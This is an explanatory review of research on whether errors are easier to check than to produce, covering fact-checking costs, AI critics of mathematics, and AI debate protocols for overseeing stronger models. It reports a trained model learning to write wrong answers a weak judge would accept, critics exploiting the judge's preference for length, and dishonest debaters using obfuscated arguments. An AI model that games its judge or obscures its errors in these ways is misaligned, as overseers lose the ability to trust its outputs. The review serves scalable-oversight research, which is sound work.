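In the most direct measurement, *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seven AI models wrote misleading news articles and an AI agent checked them with web searches. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. That is close to Brandolini's order of magnitude, but the ratio of checking cost to writing cost ranged from 3.6 to 169 depending on which model wrote the article. Most of that range came from the cost of writing, which varied from 0.13 to 4.34 cents, while checking always cost between about 15 and 22 cents.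 Accurate articles need checking too, so the result doesn't show that falsehoods are harder to check than truths.

There is little evidence on how much time or money checking takes. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three people checked each claim from AI-written answers and two more settled some cases, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. In *Scrutinizer* (2020), which tested software for checking claims against data, people checked an average of 7 claims in 20 minutes by hand and 23 with the software. There are no matching figures for the time or money spent making the claims. The checking also differed too much from Yates's, which included finding and interviewing experts, to give a general price for a fact-check.

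*Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) followed 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories about the 2022 US midterm elections. Fact-checkers addressed 63 of them, or 47%, and the median check came out four days after the story first appeared. This is consistent with checking taking a lot of work, but fact-checkers may also have ignored stories they thought unimportant. They do have limited staff. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 62% of the 141 organisations surveyed had ten or fewer full-time employees.

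Corrections written by volunteers also need checking. Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026), in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, reviewed 21 studies, many of them about the notes that users on X write to correct other people's posts. Users can write these notes much faster than professionals can publish a fact-check, but many notes never appear publicly because they don't win enough support from contributors with differing views. That requirement may keep out some bad corrections, but it also delays or blocks good ones.

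Brandolini's law also has clear exceptions. The post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives cold fusion as an example of the law, since a single anomalous experiment got a lot of attention and working out what had gone wrong took a lot of effort. A reader replied that mathematicians need very little time to reject "obviously wrong" proofs of famous problems. That speed depends partly on the errors being obvious, since subtle errors in proofs can survive for years. But a wrong proof contains its mistake, whereas the report of a surprising experiment may not, and critics may have to repeat the experiment to find it.

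## Do AI models find errors more reliably than they produce correct answers?

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained each model both to answer questions and to judge and criticise answers, so that the critic would have the same knowledge as the author. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a short text. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. Readers found deliberately hidden flaws in summaries 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms. But the models were better at telling that a summary was flawed than at explaining what was wrong with it, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

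Two years later, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people at producing answers for 13 language datasets and at picking the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models beat the human participants at producing answers but did worse than them at picking. This seems to contradict the view that judging is easier, but a comparison with people doesn't show that the models were worse at judging than at producing. In the image tests, the programs that matched pictures to captions scored higher than the program that drew the pictures. There is stronger evidence of poor judgement in a news-summary task, where GPT-4 always chose correctly when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

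Models now usually write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and the work they judge is much harder than it was then. OpenAI noted in 2022 that a person could evaluate one of the summaries in about ten minutes. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent over 500 hours labelling 200 solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, or about two and a half hours each.

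### Eight models criticise one another's mathematics

Marro and colleagues recently concluded that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them. They had eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The seven other models tried to answer each of the 352 questions, giving 2,464 question-answer pairs. The model that had written the question then acted as critic, either accepting an answer or alleging a specific error, and it reviewed its own criticism up to five times before submitting it. Critic and answerer could then argue for up to five turns each, after which the six remaining models voted on whether the allegation was right. If the vote wasn't unanimous, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided.

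A question counted only if its author's own answer survived criticism by all the other models. This left 1,897 attempts, 78 of which produced no answer. Of the 1,819 answers, the critics accepted 1,201 and faulted 618. Critics won 671 exchanges, including the 78 without an answer, so 593 of their 618 criticisms (96%) must have succeeded.

Several things made such a high rate easier to reach. About a third of the answers were bad enough for a criticism to succeed. A criticism that listed several faults succeeded if at least one was real and material. A critic could also win by showing that an answer was too unclear to check. Most of the judges were AI models, and no person reviewed their unanimous votes. People ruled on 186 allegations, including trial runs, which took about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per allegation.

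The 96% also leaves out the errors that critics missed. To get some idea of these, the researchers had GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, compare surviving answers to the same question. It marked 160 of 3,779 pairs (about 4%) as contradictory, meaning at least one answer in each was wrong. The share was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. The true number of missed errors may be higher, since two wrong answers can agree.

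The main evidence for the claim that finding errors is easier comes from another comparison. The researchers used GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort to judge which answers and critiques were correct.

| Model | Share of answers GPT-5.4 considered correct | Share of critiques GPT-5.4 agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.97 | 0.96 |
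| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Phi-4 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.16 | 0.95 |

GPT-3.5 scored much higher at critiquing mathematical answers than at producing them, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because guessing is often enough to judge an answer correctly and almost never enough to answer an open-ended question. The four strongest models did at least as well at answering as at critiquing.

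Could a critic that gave the same verdict every time score as well as these did? The published figures can't rule it out. Along with the agreement rate, Marro and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines hit rate and recall into one number. If the critic and GPT-5.4 never agree on a negative verdict, then all their agreement is on positive ones, and an agreement rate of *a* gives:

F1 = 2*a* / (1 + *a*)

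For GPT-3.5, with an agreement rate of 0.953, the formula gives 0.976, which is the published score. It matches the other seven published scores to within about 0.001. So nearly all the agreement between the critics and GPT-5.4 was on just one of the two verdicts.

A critic that always gave the same verdict would produce this pattern, and so would a count that included only allegations of error, not accepted answers. The second explanation seems more likely for the strong models. If they had judged all the other models' answers and called every one correct, GPT-5.4 would have agreed with them only about 60% of the time. The second explanation would also fit the 96% hit rate in the main experiment. The first is harder to dismiss for GPT-3.5. Only 8 of its 44 questions remained, and if those were so easy that nearly every model got them right, a critic that approved everything would have scored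 very well. On either explanation, the table doesn't show that weak models can tell sound answers from faulty ones.

Using GPT-5.4 as the standard adds another uncertainty, because its verdicts count as correct even when they are wrong. If it overlooks the same error as a critic, the critic's score goes up. This could matter most for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which come from the same company and may tend to make some of the same mistakes. If GPT-5.4 makes unrelated mistakes, the critics' scores go down. Having mathematicians grade a random sample of its verdicts would show how large these effects are.

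Marro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with each of the models, and the rankings hardly changed, even with GPT-3.5 as the judge. But people had decided only a few dozen disputes in the main experiment, so different verdicts could not have changed the rankings much, and the result is weaker evidence than it seems. In one published example, an answer misnamed a standard measure of an operator's size, and its author conceded the mistake. GPT-3.5 wrote that the criticism was valid and then voted against it.

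The experiment does support a narrower but still useful claim. When a fairly capable model alleges a specific error in a mathematical answer, and a good share of the answers being checked are wrong, the allegation is usually correct.

### Better authors make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested judging on a larger scale and measured both kinds of mistake. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters (a rough measure of size). The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts, and all had known answers. Each model answered problems and judged every model's answers, including its own. For most problems, the judges saw four correct and four wrong answers from each model.

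The researchers recorded the share of correct answers a judge accepted, which is 100% minus the false alarm rate, and the share of wrong answers it rejected, which is recall. Recall here includes rejections made for the wrong reason or without a reason.

Judges accepted more of the correct answers when the problems were easy, probably because a judge often solves the problem itself and compares results. On a hard problem, it may reject a correct answer because its own is wrong. When the researchers had another model look for such mistakes, it found them in 39% of the false rejections on hard problems. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the judges caught.

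How often a model caught wrong answers depended on how capable the model that wrote them was. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make obvious slips. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so the argument reads smoothly even though the answer is wrong.

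Models that solved more problems were generally better at judging answers too. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving ability, but on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

Judging can still be very useful at this level. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points behind the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it considered wrong, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. The filter helped the strongest answer-writing models much less because it missed more of their errors.

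These models are now old, but a test with stronger ones supports the same conclusion. Pandit and colleagues collected solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Experts labelled each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, and then 29 models tried to do the same. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three at solving the problems, with 4 completely correct solutions out of 72, and all three models caught its errors most easily.

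GPT-5 was the best judge, with a balanced accuracy of 87% on individual steps. The weaker judges failed because they approved nearly everything. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the incorrect ones. The reference checkers that flagged almost every citation had the opposite problem, and a single accuracy figure can hide either one.

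More reasoning raised the combined score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. Letting a smaller version vote many times at the lowest setting made hardly any difference. Repeated votes don't help much if a judge keeps overlooking the same gap in a proof.

### Noticing that something is wrong and finding where

Some of these results differ because some tests ask only whether a solution contains an error, while others also ask where the error is. In the tests by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 90% at deciding whether a solution contained any error, but 71% when it also had to identify the first one. The figure rose to 77% when GPT-5 labelled every step and the researchers took the first step it marked incorrect. The scores of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B imply that it found the first error in only about 1% of the flawed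 solutions.

Saunders and colleagues had found a similar pattern with summaries, where models could often tell that something was wrong without being able to explain it. A correct verdict may be enough for a filter that throws away bad answers, but a person deciding whether to believe a criticism needs something specific to check. Yes-or-no tests therefore tend to make models look like better critics than they are.

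Finding an error may also require somewhat different skills from answering the question. In *AudioProcessBench*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had six models reason step by step about recordings of speech, music and other sounds, then asked 11 models to mark the faulty steps. The benchmark contains 23,497 steps. Its overall score averages three tasks: finding faulty steps, detecting particular types of error and choosing the best of several answers. Random guessing scores about 37.

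The models that answered best were often good critics too, including the two strongest open models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1. But there were clear exceptions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered relatively well but scored only 42 as a critic, below the 46 scored by a smaller model from the same family. Gemma-3n-E4B gave fewer correct answers but scored 50 as a critic. How well a model answers therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will criticise, at least among models of this size.

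Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored highest, at 68, but the labels may have favoured it. Two AI models, one of them Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, made the initial labels. People reviewed every disagreement that the researchers kept, but only a sample of the cases where the two models agreed. If both models made the same labelling mistake, it usually stayed in, and a related model such as Gemini-3-Flash may have been more likely to repeat it.

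### How many errors the test contains

Recognising a fact is one of the clearest cases in which models judge better than they produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a disease that doesn't exist. The models learned to recognise a correct statement of a fact before they could supply the fact themselves. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to supply the original facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

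The advantage came with a weakness. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a critic like that would let outdated claims through. Commercial models showed a milder form of this problem with the weekly Billboard song chart. They were less likely to reject an incorrect position for a song if the song had held that position a week earlier or later.

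For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average of 84%. However, random guessing would average 50% at judging scores and would almost never produce the right one. GPT-5.4's judging was 68% of the way from guessing to perfection, so the fairer comparison is between 68% and 50%, which narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to 18.

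The answer also depends on how many of the proposed scores are wrong. The 84% figure applies when half are wrong. If only 100 of 1,000 proposed scores were wrong, GPT-5.4 would reject 88 of those, along with 180 of the 900 correct ones, so only a third of its objections would be right. It would be right about 81% of the time overall, whereas a model that accepted every score would be right 90%. Davidson and colleagues include a measure that allows for this by subtracting what a model would earn by always giving whichever single verdict works best.

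The other tests also contain far more errors than one would hope to find in finished work. Zhou and colleagues aimed for half right and half wrong. In *Hard2Verify* 42% of the steps are incorrect, and in *AudioProcessBench* 41% are. The last two figures are the rates at which mistakes actually occurred, but the questions were hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores in *Hard2Verify* imply that about 83% of its objections are right, but if only 2% of the steps were incorrect and nothing else changed, that would fall to about 12%.

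### Critics of their own work

Pandit and colleagues also tested whether checking a solution is easier than producing it. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On all but a few problems, the models labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The researchers took this as a hopeful sign that a checker may not have to be as powerful as the best solvers.

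The comparison sets a low bar, however. Suppose a model gets 6 of the 10 steps in a solution right. If it then marks all 10 correct, 6 of its labels are right, so its checking score equals its solving score even though it has checked nothing. Each error it catches adds one to the checking score, and each correct step it marks wrong takes one away. The checking score is therefore higher exactly when more than half of the steps it marks wrong are wrong. That isn't hard when the solution has so many errors, and a model could do it while missing most of them.

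A model may be an especially poor critic of itself, because whatever led it to make a mistake may also lead it to approve the mistake. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, four of the six models that had written the reasoning were worse at judging their own work than other models' work. The two best open critics had the largest gaps. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors when the errors were its own. They connect this with earlier experiments in which language models had trouble correcting their own mistakes on hard reasoning problems.

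But strong models also make errors that are harder for anyone to catch. This might explain why a good model is worse at finding errors in its own work than in the work of weaker models. GPT-5 also did worst on errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that those errors were hard in general. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give several equally good critics the same solutions and see whether the model that wrote them does worse than the rest.

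A critic model from a different company can still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Davidson and colleagues asked models from OpenAI and Google for closing values of the S&P 500 share index. Both companies' models were right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions over twice as often as they would by chance. Someone using one model to check the other would therefore miss more errors than the models' separate accuracies suggest.

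Self-correction also requires the model to replace what it has criticised with something better. Saunders and colleagues tested this with summaries. Their large models improved their summaries with the help of their own critiques, but the small ones did not. The results seemed at least as good when the model rewrote a summary eight times without any critique and kept the version it rated highest. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the model's ability to recognise a better summary, rather than from the critiques.

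A model that often doubts correct answers can make its work worse by revising it. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 answers right and then reviews them all. It doubts 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 12 of the 80 right ones, and replaces all 22. If half of the replacements are right, it ends up with 79 correct answers, one fewer than before. If it had doubted only 4 of the right answers, it would have ended up with 83.

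## Can a judge in a debate tell sound criticism from unsound?

A model that reviews its own answers can act on a bad criticism because nobody else gets to reply. AI debate adds an opponent who can reply and a judge who decides between the two sides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

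### Arguing down to one small step

Two models, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks a winner. Because each wants to win, each has a reason to expose the other's bad criticisms. In an example by Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks.

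A debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, so the judge has to settle only the step where the argument ends. Suppose a conclusion rests on 100 sub-claims, all of which must be true, and one of them is false. A judge who checks one at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and needs 50 checks for an even chance. If the opposing debater, Bob, knows that number 63 is false, he names it and the judge checks only that one. If all 100 are true and Bob names number 63 anyway, the judge checks it and Bob loses. The judge needs only one check in either case, because the rules make Bob commit to one sub-claim.

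The judge still has to get that one step right. Suppose the judge would wrongly reject 5 of 100 true sub-claims. A random check would pick one of those 5 only 5% of the time, but a dishonest Bob who knows which ones they are can pick one every time.

### What the PSPACE result assumes

Irving and colleagues proved that, for any question in PSPACE, a weak judge limited to polynomial time can in principle get the right answer from a debate of polynomially many turns, provided both sides play as well as possible. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. It includes everything in NP and coNP, and also questions such as who wins a game of limited length.

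Suppose Alice claims, in a debate before a judge, that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong. Bob challenges that one, and they repeat the process on that half. After ten halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. For all numbers of up to 100 digits, they would need about 332 halvings, which is still manageable for the judge.

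Bob's job is much harder, because he must know the true count in each half. Finding these counts would take around 10⁵⁰ steps for 100-digit numbers with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. The theorem doesn't account for this work, because it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that the early work assumed an AI able to solve the hardest problems in PSPACE. The theorem also replaces the human judge with an algorithm that never makes a mistake.

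Whether training with debate leads to honesty depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They present the claim as something to test in each setting, and the theorem doesn't establish it for real models or human judges.

### When neither side can find the error

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-argument problem.

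In the example with 100 sub-claims, Bob can now say only that there is a mistake somewhere. He is right, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge could hardly tell the two cases apart. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false sub-claim. If the judge checks 10 sub-claims at random and all are true, the chance that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to 47%. If the judge checks 50 and all are true, the chance is still 33%. With a million sub-claims, even finding 1,000 true ones would barely lower the chance from 50%.

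Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. It is known not to be prime, but nobody has published its factors. In a slightly tidied version of their example, a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into two ranges, and claims that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of the ranges does, but not which. Anyone who could always tell which range contains the factor could find it by dividing that range again and again, about a thousand times, so telling which claim is false is about as hard as factoring the number.

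They didn't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They were more worried about the physics arguments. For every physics question they studied, they could construct misleading arguments that looked like honest ones. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. For some of them to win, the judge had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

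An expert with long experience may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer yet unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Recchia and colleagues warn that in such cases debate training could reward the answer that is easier to defend over the one that is more likely to be true.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that the hope raised by the PSPACE result was too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that someone with the same limit could verify.

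### Writing everything out, or putting a probability on each step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a form of debate that avoids obfuscation by making one debater, Alice, write out her full reasoning. The other, Bob, names the step where he thinks she went wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Each debater can also question separate copies of the other, which makes it harder for either to change their story to suit the question. If the reasoning has *T* steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements however large *T* is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

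The guarantee holds only if Alice can produce all of her reasoning in a form that a person could check in full, given enough time. This may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may have a short justification that it can follow, while the version that people could follow is too long to write out.

Human judgements also vary, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. She estimates that 75% of people would agree the flaw is clear. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

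Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long piece of reasoning, so the protocol needs a limit, *K*, on how much they can affect the conclusion. If no estimate is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion must change by at most *K* points. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the judge saves work on long arguments only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. With the constants in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 would require about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. The theorem shows that this number doesn't grow with the length of the work, but it would have to be far smaller for the method to be practical.

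*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces prover-estimator debate, in which Alice divides her claim into sub-claims without having to write everything out. Bob gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that sub-claim in the same way. If neither of them can find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, Bob wins.

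Suppose again that one of the 100 sub-claims in Alice's argument is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 99% probability of being true, and Alice can't show that any particular figure is wrong. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%, so her argument fails, as it should. But if all 100 are true, a dishonest Bob can give the same figures. Alice would then have to convince the judge that one of them should be 100% instead of 99%, and that difference may be too small to establish, so a sound argument can fail too.

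To win reliably, an honest Alice needs an argument that the researchers call stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't greatly affect its conclusion. An argument that needs only 90 of 100 tests to be reliable would qualify, because its conclusion is still nearly certain if each test has a 99% chance of being reliable. To defeat it, Bob would have to give much lower figures, and Alice could then show that they were wrong. The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice can win if her argument is stable and made of solvable sub-claims. An honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is obfuscated, using computing effort comparable to hers.

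The protocol therefore protects the judge from false claims but also rejects some true ones. Christiano's advice to send back work that is too hard to check has the same drawback. This may be acceptable when a false claim could be dangerous, but nobody knows how many important arguments are stable. An earlier version of the theorem also defined stability incorrectly, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

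### Experiments with human and AI judges

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that was given only six pixels of each image, and it identified 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Neither could lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested misleading selection of evidence but not false statements.

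Later experiments used language, with mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the clearest early successes came from tasks where the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. Debate's advantage weakened when the judge could read it too, which suggests that the debaters had partly been helping the judge find evidence rather than evaluate it.

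Debate also looked good because it was usually compared with consultancy, a fairly weak baseline. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and researchers typically assigned the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many errors in consultancies with human judges arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

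*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers before and after they read a debate. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

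The improvement is encouraging, but the final score isn't high for a choice between two answers. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges ended up right, and if all 92 had guessed, at least 53 would be right about 9% of the time. Groups whose answers the researchers combined by weighted voting did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges gave less consistent results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the question. When the panel members were alike, minorities that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer corrected it. In more varied panels, the opposite happened.

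Elasky and colleagues used programming and logic problems, and the judge could see the full problem and the proposed answer. One model proposed an answer, and a second model of the same kind acted as critic and could agree or disagree with it. In the baseline, the first model chose its own answer and defended it without a critic, so no model had to argue for something false. Each score below is the average of how well the judge recognised correct answers and how well it recognised incorrect ones.

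| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score from adding a critic | Correct verdicts in debate for which the judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 91% |
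| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In all five pairs, the stronger model was right more often when checking answers than when producing them. But debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, especially since both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the other two.

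If the successful judges had reliably separated the critic's good objections from its bad ones, they should have been more accurate than the critic. Their scores were within 3 points of the critic's, so there is little sign that they improved on it overall, though they may have reached some different verdicts. The critics themselves rarely invented objections, and most of their mistakes were to approve wrong answers. Rebuttals hardly mattered, since the judge reached the same verdict without them 94% to 99% of the time.

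Critics may behave differently when training rewards them for winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge would accept. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when it trained on the true answers.

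These results depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In earlier trials without this limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The model solved slightly under 66% of the problems when training began. If its accuracy was still near that level, about two-thirds of the criticisms the judge upheld were of correct answers. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. The word limit worked, but it also kept critics from fully explaining some valid points. Rebuttals were more useful here than in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, because an extra round of debate made up for a weaker judge.

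### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

These experiments measure how often the judge is right about an answer, which can be very different from how often the critic's objections are right. Suppose a critic objects to 50 wrong answers but identifies a real mistake in only 30. A judge who rejects all 50 answers is right every time, even though 20 of the objections are wrong. If training rewards the critic for all 50 objections, it rewards the 20 wrong ones too.

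Recchia and colleagues designed *FindTheFlaws* so that researchers could measure this difference. For one of its five datasets, they took 191 graduate-level science questions and prepared a correct and a flawed solution to each. GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and experts, most of them with doctorates, revised most of the drafts to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert. The experts also marked the step with the first error. The researchers then asked five models to judge the solutions and explain any errors, and had a Claude model compare the explanations with the experts' notes.

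| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions where it named the marked error | Correct solutions wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

The percentages for o3-mini mean that it rejected 183 flawed solutions and 85 correct ones. So 68% of its rejections were of flawed solutions, but at most 44% identified the error that the experts had marked. The 44% may be too low, since a model could name a different real error. Even a model that could compare the flawed solution with the correct one agreed with the experts about the first error only 74% of the time. All five models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

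The experts' notes are not a perfect standard for medical questions either. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but the two assigned to the same question agreed on the answer only 61% of the time. On the questions that the researchers considered reliable, o3-mini identified the flaw recorded in the experts' notes for 66% of the wrong answers, compared with 34% for a clinician working separately.

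Another dataset comes closer to the judge's task in a debate. Models first decided whether short programs were correct, and then whether arguments about such programs had reached the right verdict. The arguments didn't help much. Four of the five models scored within about two points of their accuracy on the first task, and o3-mini fell from 97% to 90%. The comparison is rough because half the programs were faulty but two-thirds of the arguments were wrong. Each model also saw only one side's argument at a time, so an opposing argument might have helped.

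The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for a bad reason. A judge who checks only whether the program works would accept all of them. A programmer had found a flaw in each argument, but the best model, o3-mini, named the same flaw in only 24% of them, and a second programmer did so in 26%. These rates may be low partly because people disagree about what counts as a flaw.

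## How often do claims and criticisms in research hold up?

In most of the debate experiments, somebody already knew the right answer and could compare the judge's verdict with it. Researchers working on open questions have no known answer to compare with, so they learn whether a claim or criticism was right only if someone checks it. Mathematics is the best case because mathematicians can in principle check claims and criticisms completely.

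### Thirteen useful answers to 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tried an AI system on 700 problems that the site listed as open. An AI verifier filtered the system's answers, and human experts graded those that remained.

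Experts reached a clear verdict on 200 candidate solutions that an AI had already screened. They still judged 137 (68.5%) flawed and 63 (31.5%) technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) meaningfully correct. Most of the other 50 answered a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended. Nobody knows how many good answers the AI verifier rejected, and most of the 700 problems produced nothing for the experts to grade, so 13 out of 700 doesn't measure how often the system was right.

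Later accounts agree on the total of 13 but not on how many of the solutions were new. The study's abstract counts 5 new solutions and 8 already in the literature, and Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, use those figures. The detailed results in the revised version of February 2026 give 4 and 9. *LeanMarathon* (2026) and Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, also count four new solutions. Four is therefore the better figure, but it could still fall, because a single earlier paper can refute a claim that a solution is new, and searching can't prove that no such paper exists. The count had already dropped once, when Feng and colleagues reclassified problem 935 as a rediscovery.

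Grading the solutions took more than reading the proofs. For problem 75, the researchers had a correct solution and were searching the logs to find out whether the system had rediscovered an old argument or copied it. After consulting outside experts, they learned that the problem on the website was not the one Erdős had intended. The site had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it.

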